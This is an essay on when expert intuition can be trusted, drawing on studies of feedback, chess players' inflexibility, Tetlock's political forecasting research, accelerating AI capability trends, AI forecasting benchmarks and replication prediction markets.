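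On a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green, black comes up 48.6 percent of the time, whatever happened before. Gamblers still come to believe in patterns, such as that black is due after five reds in a row. A gambler who wrote down every spin that followed five reds would eventually see that black was no more likely than usual. Complete records would only have made the typhoid physician more confident in his method.

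The remedies also differ. A hospital could have exposed the physician's mistake by making him wash his hands, and an employer can sometimes follow the careers of rejected applicants. The roulette player has no comparable remedy. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict less accurately in a kind environment with a lot of random noise than in some wicked ones.

Their fourth kind of mismatch blurs the distinction, though. If looks have nothing to do with performance, the manager is relying on a worthless cue rather than learning from a distorted sample. The case still differs from roulette because better cues may exist, and the manager is ignoring them. Kahneman and Klein describe baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn but were overly influenced by players' appearance and often insensitive to variables that mattered.

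Hiring usually provides weak cues and incomplete feedback. Waters and Gobet cite a 2020 study by Yu and Kuncel in which psychologists at a consulting firm predicted candidates' later performance. Their predictions correlated at 0.15 with later evaluations, while a statistical formula reached 0.32. The cues therefore had some validity, but not much. Employers also seldom learn how the candidates they rejected would have done.

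### Experiments on feedback

*Expertise*, a chapter of course notes on decision making, describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which people learned almost nothing from fast, clear feedback. Seventy-two business students each made 20 offers for a company. After each offer, they immediately saw the result and its effect on their money. In the standard version of this problem, the company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any offer that at least equals it.

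Offering $60 seems reasonable but loses money on average, because the owner will accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Companies bought for $60 are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyers, so buyers lose $15 on average. The same reasoning applies to any other offer, so the best offer is nothing. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this.

Each student got a clear result every round, but the results were confusing as a series. A student who offered $60 every time could expect about eight refusals, eight losses and four profits in 20 rounds, and the profits would make the strategy look better than it was. The course notes conclude that the students gained no expertise even though the environment met the conditions for it. That conclusion is too strong, because 20 offers are too few to count as prolonged practice. But the experiment is consistent with Karelaia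 and Hogarth's finding that being told only the outcomes often doesn't help people in short laboratory tasks. Because every student got the same kind of feedback, the experiment can't show whether slower or vaguer feedback would have been worse.

Incomplete feedback can push people's estimates in a predictable direction. A shop that stocks 100 coats a month learns the exact demand when some are left over, but not when it sells out. If customers want 60, 90, 120 and 150 coats over four months, the shop sells 60, 90, 100 and 100. Average sales are 87.5, while average demand is 105. Larrick and Feiler report that, in research they published with Jordan Tong in 2013, people who received this kind of feedback came to underestimate demand, even when they had training in the basics of supply management and incentives to be accurate.

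Better samples can help people make better judgments. In a 2011 study, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes one after another for probability problems that most people get wrong. The participants were quite accurate and confident in their judgments. They may have done better than the business students because they only had to notice how often something happened, whereas the students had to work out a strategy.

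None of these experiments varied how long people waited for results, so they don't measure the harm done by delay. Someone who makes one forecast a week about events five years away will make about 260 before learning how the first turned out. Delay also makes results harder to interpret. Larrick and Feiler note that emergency physicians see how a patient does at first but not the long-term outcome, which also depends on later treatment and the patient's behavior. The patients who come back are not a representative sample either.

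People can also learn from cases other than their own. Medical students learn from thousands of earlier studies before they treat anyone, and pilots practice rare emergencies in simulators. A physician who gets poor feedback on their own cases may therefore still have sound judgment, if someone has tested what the profession teaches. Without such tests, a profession can teach a mistake for centuries, as doctors did with bloodletting.

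### Questions to ask about a task

These studies suggest some questions to ask before relying on someone's intuition:

- What exactly is the person judging, and has anyone measured skill at that task and not just at the profession in general?
- Is there evidence that the available cues predict the outcome, apart from the experts' reputation or their agreement with one another?
- How many similar cases has the person judged, and in how many did they learn the result?
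- How soon does the result arrive, and could the person explain it away?
- Which results does the person never see?
- Do the person's own actions change the results?
- How might the new case differ from the ones the person learned from?
- If the person has had little feedback, are they drawing on knowledge that other people have tested?

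## Experiments in which the rules change

Experts who learned from a fair sample of cases can still go wrong if their field changes afterwards. In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise that look alike until the field changes. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. According to *Under the hood of Adaptive Expertise*, which summarizes the idea for teachers, adaptive experts also understand why and when their procedures work, which helps them with new problems. Two cooks may make equally good custard from the same recipe, but if the eggs run out, the cook who knows that eggs thicken the custard has a better chance of finding a substitute.

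It is easy to call people adaptive after they have adapted. A real test has to change the task and see who copes.

### Bridge, tax law and baseball

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's deeper structure hurt experts more than novices, though novices suffered more from changes to how the game looked. Wiley (1998) reports in *Expertise as mental set* that the experts had more trouble than novices when the bidding procedure changed. The usual explanation is that experienced players bid almost automatically and so find it hard to stop bidding in the old way.

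Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the experts still beat the novices at the altered game, although their performance had fallen more. Suppose that experts score 80 under the old rules and 60 under the new ones, while novices score 40 and 35. The experts have lost four times as many points but still play better. Novices have less skill to lose, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the changes in appearance hurt novices more than experts.

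In a 1991 study that Wiley describes, expert accountants who had just read about a tax law disqualifying certain standard business deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. In Wiley's own experiment, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word-association puzzles in which baseball suggested a wrong answer.

Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested experts outside their expertise. Knowing baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles, and bridge with new rules is a new game in which nobody is an expert yet. This is a fair criticism of the claim that expertise makes people inflexible within their own field. But when a field changes, its professionals are in the same position as the bridge players, and they may not notice the change.

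### Chess players who miss the better move

Bilalić and colleagues adapted a classic demonstration by Abraham Luchins to test experts in their own field. Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by one method. He then gave them a puzzle that needed a simpler method, and 64 percent failed it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practiced the first method.

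The chess version used a position with two ways to force checkmate. The "smothered mate", which all young players learn, took five moves. A less familiar mate took three. Players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw an almost identical position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate was impossible. Weaker players saw only this second position.

| Players | Number | Found the shorter win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
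|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

The masters and candidate masters all found the shorter win once the familiar one was removed, so they were capable of finding it. When the familiar win was available, experts did about as well as players rated about 600 points lower did without it.

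Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who missed the shorter win searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a later eye-movement study by the same researchers, found that a player's first idea keeps drawing attention to the parts of the board that fit it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives. Deciding to consider other options is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

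Other experts did not expect this result. Twelve strong players looked at both solutions and predicted that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one, and one of the twelve said that no master would miss it.

In a second experiment, players looked for the best move in four more ordinary positions. International masters and grandmasters found it 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. The strongest players often saw the best move immediately. On the three positions where the comparison was possible, when players didn't see the move immediately, the strongest still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

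The third experiment most closely resembles a change in a field's conditions. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position in which a well-known plan worked. In the next position, a bishop stood on a different square, which spoiled the plan, and all twelve rejected it. In the last position, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. They had correctly learned that the bishop's position ruled it out, and they kept applying that lesson when it no longer held.

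Experts do better when the familiar idea is plainly bad. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found that all their experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. An old habit may be most likely to mislead experts while it still works fairly well, because then nothing prompts them to look further.

Chess players also lose some of their skill when they leave their specialty, even though the rules stay the same. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2008), Bilalić and colleagues compared players of similar strength who specialized in different openings. They remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players rated 200 points higher, who would normally score about three points in every four games against them. They followed a few lines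 deeply in familiar positions but looked at more options in less depth in unfamiliar ones. They may therefore have known when a position was unfamiliar, which would make their weaker intuitions less dangerous.

### Do experts become rigid?

The management scholar Erik Dane argued in 2010 that expertise tends to bring rigidity, which he called cognitive entrenchment. As people master a field, their understanding of how its parts fit together becomes more stable. That makes them efficient but less able to adapt to new conditions or think of radically different ideas. Dane expected less entrenchment in experts whose field keeps changing or who give some attention to matters outside it.

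The chess results count against a simple version of this argument, since the strongest players were the most flexible. Novices weren't more flexible either. All the players below candidate master who tried the two-solution checkmate problem missed the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues see a similar pattern in a 2000 study of experts in fighting bushfires. Most of the experts made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread depending on how the researchers presented the problem, but one senior expert did not. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise.

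This conclusion is reasonable for chess, although it rests on only a few grandmasters. It is harder to extend to a field whose rules have changed. The grandmasters probably did well because they knew more patterns, including rare ones, and could judge positions more accurately. Such knowledge helps when experience in the field already contains the better answer. After the rules change, even the best experts have had no chance to learn the new patterns. Neither the chess experiments nor the bridge study shows that the top experts in the old game would be the quickest to master a new one.

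### Training for adaptability

Researchers know much less about how to produce adaptive skill than about how to describe it. Ward and colleagues collected 140 publications on expertise and adaptation. Most of the evidence was about the transfer of knowledge rather than adaptive skill, according to Whole School SEND, a British organization that supports teachers of pupils with special needs.

Practicing a new method may only replace one habit with another. In a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, 10 of 12 chess players used a familiar checkmate and missed two shorter ones. After practicing problems that used one of the shorter solutions, they returned to the original position and found that solution but still missed the other.

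Teaching people a general method for flexible thinking doesn't look promising. Bilalić and colleagues infer from their study of chess specialists that knowledge of a particular area matters more than all-purpose strategies. It seems better to combine fluency in a procedure with an understanding of why it works. Rehearsing a technique appears to help teachers adapt it, perhaps because a fluent teacher has more attention to spare for the class. The psychologist Daniel Schwartz likewise argued in a lecture, reported by University Times in *What kind of instruction puts students on the path to expertise?* (2010), that students need to learn both efficiency and innovation. Varied practice should help too, since a person who has seen a rule fail is more likely to know its limits. These recommendations are plausible, but none comes from an experiment showing that trained experts later coped better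 when their field changed.

### A change of pace in AI

People who work with AI have to form their intuitions in a field that keeps changing. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into a single index. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, it found that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers.

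METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The gap between these rates soon becomes large for a model that starts at one hour:

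| Time passed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | About 100 hours |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting various curves to early data and checking how well they predicted later results. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, in which models had only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

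The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Progress may be slower where success is harder to define. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

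Whether anything seems to have changed can depend on the measure, even on the same task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. One of its measures is how much less computing a model needs than the best expert to reach the same result. This advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's, regardless of computing, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

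An engineer who uses AI models every day gets fast, clear feedback, so their sense of what today's models can do may be very good. But it goes out of date. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an impression formed a year ago comes from models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long. In Hogarth's terms, the engineer's experience includes kinds of case that no longer occur. An engineer who correctly decided in 2024 not to give a model a certain job may, like the chess players who dismissed the plan, keep refusing after the reason no longer applies. If a model still does the old tasks well, the engineer has little reason to test it on harder ones.

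Intuitions about the pace of progress can also go out of date. When Ajeya Cotra and Benjamin Todd, who both write about the future of AI, made forecasts, they had years of data on the slower trend and much less on the faster one, and they couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, started from the long-run rate and adjusted it upward somewhat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes forecasts that often fell halfway between the two trends. Both concluded that they had been too cautious, although their compromise was sensible at the time because a few months of fast progress can be luck.

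However, a field can change constantly but at a fairly regular rate, and then even an outdated trend can be a better guide than an accurate memory of last year's models. In the table's example, someone who assumed that models would not change would be wrong by a factor of ten after a year, compared with a factor of three for someone who extended the old seven-month trend.

The rate of growth also seems to be more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled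 people on the harder tasks, but this remains untested.

A trend is most useful to forecasters who know what drives it, because they can watch for signs that the causes are changing. AI's growing role in AI research may be such a sign. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so forecasters outside the company can't fully examine why the pace changed.

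## Forecasting tournaments on world politics

World politics can also change in ways that make experience a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting impossible, relying largely on a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1984 Tetlock was a member of a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes how renowned experts on the committee made authoritative predictions that contradicted one another, and how counterarguments had no effect on them. Tetlock decided to collect predictions precise enough to score.

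### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had recruited 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. They came from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, and answered questions inside and outside their fields. Most questions had three possible answers, such as inflation rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. The main questions concerned events one, three or five years ahead.

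Published counts of the forecasts differ. WNYC Studios gives more than 82,000 by the end of the study in 2003, while an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock in the online magazine Cato Unbound gives about 28,000. Both may be right, because the larger figure probably counts the three probabilities in each answer separately, and a third of 82,000 is about 27,000.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a person's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't. He compared their scores with those of experts from other fields, simple statistical rules, and a strategy of treating every answer as equally likely (the "dart-throwing chimpanzee").

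Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists had trouble beating experts from other fields. The specialists also struggled to beat base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that rules predicting that the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did far better.

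The comparison with other experts suggests that specializing added little to accuracy. It doesn't show that knowing about politics is useless, because a non-specialist, such as an economist answering questions about Russian politics, still knows a good deal about how governments behave.

### Did the experts do no better than chance?

Many readers drew a harsher conclusion. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote in *Wired* that the experts picked the right answer less than 33 percent of the time, so a chimpanzee would have beaten most of them. Tetlock and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and they deny that the book showed experts to be no better than a chimpanzee at forecasting. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names serious overconfidence as the major finding.

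Overconfidence can make a knowledgeable expert score worse than chance. Suppose that three answers are equally common and that an expert's favorite is right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The expert always gives the favorite 80 percent and the other two answers 10 percent each. Averaged over the three answers, the expert's Brier score is 0.277 (lower is better), while the chimpanzee, which gives each answer an equal probability, scores 0.222. If the expert had the same knowledge but gave the favorite 45 percent and split the rest evenly, the score would be 0.215, slightly better than the chimpanzee's.

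The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005). Tetlock had avoided questions that would strike experts as dumb, which excluded those on which a field has a solid consensus. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but that Tetlock's book provides no evidence against their core findings. He also argued that supplying the possible answers favors random guessing, which will often pick correctly from three options but would almost never name the next president of Nigeria without a list.

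Caplan is right about what the book can show. His objection also weakens the comparison with experts from other fields, because specialists may have their biggest advantage on the questions Tetlock left out. It does less to explain why statistical rules won, since the rules faced the same hard questions. People also tend to consult political experts about the matters on which experts disagree.

Tetlock has since objected to politicians and commentators who cite him as a reason to ignore experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book to dismiss expert opinion about the consequences of Brexit. He says ignoring experts completely is dangerous, but doesn't claim they will be right.

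### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

The experts differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine information from many sources, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Gardner and Tetlock noticed that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes "however". Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

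Part of the reason was how foxes and hedgehogs responded to surprises. Tetlock calculated how far each expert's estimate should have moved after an unexpected result, given what the expert had said beforehand. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved about 59 percent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. If the evidence should have lowered an expert's estimate from 80 percent to 40, a typical fox would have ended at about 56 percent and a typical hedgehog at 72. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Foxes were also less likely to remember their old forecasts as better than they were.

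Tetlock also found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than obscure ones. He couldn't tell from this whether fame makes people careless or producers prefer guests with a bold, simple story, though hedgehogs supply such stories more easily. Prominent experts have little reason to find out how accurate they are. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that high-status forecasters who give numbers can at best keep their status and more often risk losing it. Many prefer a phrase like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

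### Superforecasters

The US intelligence community later sponsored a tournament in which Tetlock and colleagues entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) analyzes more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants knew more about politics than the general public and scored higher on intelligence tests, but they were not all specialists.

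Some forecasters were reliably better than others. If the best scores in one period had been due to luck, the top forecasters should have fallen back to the average in the next, but forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent. Open-minded people and those who scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge were more accurate. So were people trained in probability and people who worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasoning. Tetlock called the most accurate participants superforecasters.

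These results fit Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since participants made many forecasts and learned the outcomes fairly soon. But they don't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of talent, training and teamwork. Superforecasters also look up base rates, write down their reasons and revise their numbers, so their record is weak evidence of how good their first hunches are.

The project also found better ways to combine forecasts. Suppose two advisers each put the chance of an event at 70 percent, one from satellite images and the other from intercepted messages. Someone who started at 50 percent and regarded the two sources as independent should multiply the advisers' odds, 7 to 3 each, to get about 84 percent. If both advisers had read the same report, 70 percent would still be the best estimate. Tetlock therefore recommends moving a group's average further from 50 percent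 when its members have more diverse information.

Superforecasters could predict events further ahead than other participants, though not very far in historical terms. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock estimated that they were about as accurate 400 days before an event as regular participants were at 80 days. The tournament had not asked about much longer periods, and he had found in earlier work that questions five years ahead were very hard. Kahneman had mentioned that about seven shuffles remove all order from a deck of cards, and Tetlock wondered how long it takes before the present offers no reliable information about the future.

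### Intelligence analysts

Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly, but he wrote before anyone had scored a large set of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from working analysts' reports. The analysts belonged to a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The analysts' calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

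*Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014) quotes *The Economist*'s summary that the predictions were right about three-quarters of the time. That figure means little by itself, because someone who always predicts no change will also be right most of the time in a quiet period. Good discrimination is more impressive because it requires distinguishing the cases where something changes from those where nothing does.

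The analysts had some advantages over Tetlock's experts. In Policy Options, Mandel gives the example of a forecast that two countries were very unlikely (1 in 10) to choose to start a war in the next six months, a much shorter period than five years. Analysts could also choose what to predict, whereas Tetlock's experts had to answer his questions.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy topics explained the good results. It covers 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 contained a word such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into a number. These forecasts were again very good and, if anything, too cautious. Those in the reports' key judgments were as good as the rest, which suggests that the analysts had not scored well by padding their reports with safe predictions. The analysis excluded the other 44 percent, so the analysts' vaguest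 statements remain untested.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Few old forecasts about the distant future are precise enough to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that the data needed to check even the precise ones may no longer exist. Tetlock had asked some long-range questions as a sideline to his main study, but he and his colleagues could not score the 25-year answers until 2022.

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues picked these topics because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a sporting chance. Fifteen of the participants were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group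 were experts on borders. The table gives their average Brier scores:

| Topic | Years ahead | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
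| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rate is hard to beat here because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear experts clearly beat it over 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-experts. When experts put the chance above 50 percent, their forecasts were false alarms 23 percent of the time, about half as often as those of non-experts.

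Border experts had no such advantage. They gave a 37 percent chance to the borders that changed within 25 years, slightly less than the 41 percent that non-experts gave. Errors in border forecasts also grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors in nuclear weapons forecasts.

The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, one in response to the other, so even these three cases were not independent. Tetlock and colleagues treated 126 combinations of candidate and period as separate cases in their statistical tests, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They acknowledge the study's flaws, including its small samples and a scale that made people choose between 0 and 10 percent for unlikely events, with 65 percent of all answers being zero.

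Even so, the experts' success is evidence against the claim that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They spent about a minute on each country, so their judgments were more intuitive than a superforecaster's researched estimates. They also can't have learned from feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster made exceptions for South Asia and North Korea, where national feeling was stronger than sanctions, and judged that North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. Knowledge of weapons programs and regional politics seems to have made up for the lack of practice at long-range forecasting, although the border experts' knowledge did not make up for theirs.

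Kahneman and Klein's claim is more plausible for events that depend on particular people. Tetlock and colleagues agree that it would be far-fetched to expect anyone to name the US president 25 years in advance.

Long-range forecasts also require people to add up risk correctly over time. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war becomes 63 percent over a century. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance in the next 5 years should give it 36 percent over 10 years and 67 percent over 25, unless they expect the risk to change. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

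The same study shows how much a forecasting record can depend on one event. Nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, and non-experts gave 13 percent. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

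### AI forecasting systems

AI systems now compete on the same kinds of questions as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected that AI would catch up in November.

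It happened sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, runs searches, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8 on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50 percent every time scores 50. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

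In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, while the AI systems answered different questions later. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

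Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had received. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't demonstrably beat the price either, so this is a weakness of the market questions as a test of skill, human or AI.

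Metaculus, a forecasting site, holds a more direct contest. Its ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
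| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Human professionals still took the top four individual places. In the spring, according to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the 99 shared questions. In a separate public contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first.

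That last count comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. A year earlier he had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. Language models also lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from life experience, but he now thinks that sense matters less than he had believed. People often rely on it in place of research that would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of that research in half an hour. For example, one system read Amharic election results to answer a question about Ethiopia. If he is right, some of what looks like intuitive skill in human forecasters is a substitute for analysis they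 don't have time to do.

Equal accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, and they did significantly worse. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still. A bad economy might both help the Democrats win and cause the crash, so a correct conditional forecast wouldn't show whether their victory had made a crash more likely.

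Researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to check causal forecasts because the game, unlike history, can be rerun. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

Nobody yet knows how quickly AI systems lose accuracy on long-range questions. The spring Metaculus questions all concerned events between January and May 2026. Testing today's systems on old questions would avoid waiting decades for results, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests, for instance through misdated search results. Short-run scores are a weak substitute for long-run ones. In the 25-year study, non-experts had a lower (better) Brier score on nuclear weapons than on borders at every horizon, but the gap more than doubled between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts.

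## Studies of researchers predicting experimental results

Tetlock's political experts often waited years to learn whether they were right, and some of their questions may have been impossible to predict. Asking scientists to predict experimental results removes much of this difficulty. The questions are in their own field, and the answers usually come within months and are clear enough to score. The scientists have to record their predictions before the results are out, because people who know a result tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it.

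### Which findings replicate

A replication repeats a published experiment with new participants to see whether the result holds up. In four large replication projects, researchers also predicted the outcomes. They first answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market, where a contract paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the traders as a group saw a 70 percent chance of success. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the results, counting any forecast of at least 50 percent as a prediction of success:

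| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The researchers clearly had some ability to predict the results, since always predicting failure would have been right only 51 percent of the time. But they were too optimistic, and in the economics project they did no better than someone who predicted success every time.

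Later work gives similar figures. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49 percent of 164 social science papers replicated. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked forecasts against 37 replications and found markets were right 73 percent of the time and structured group discussions 68 percent.

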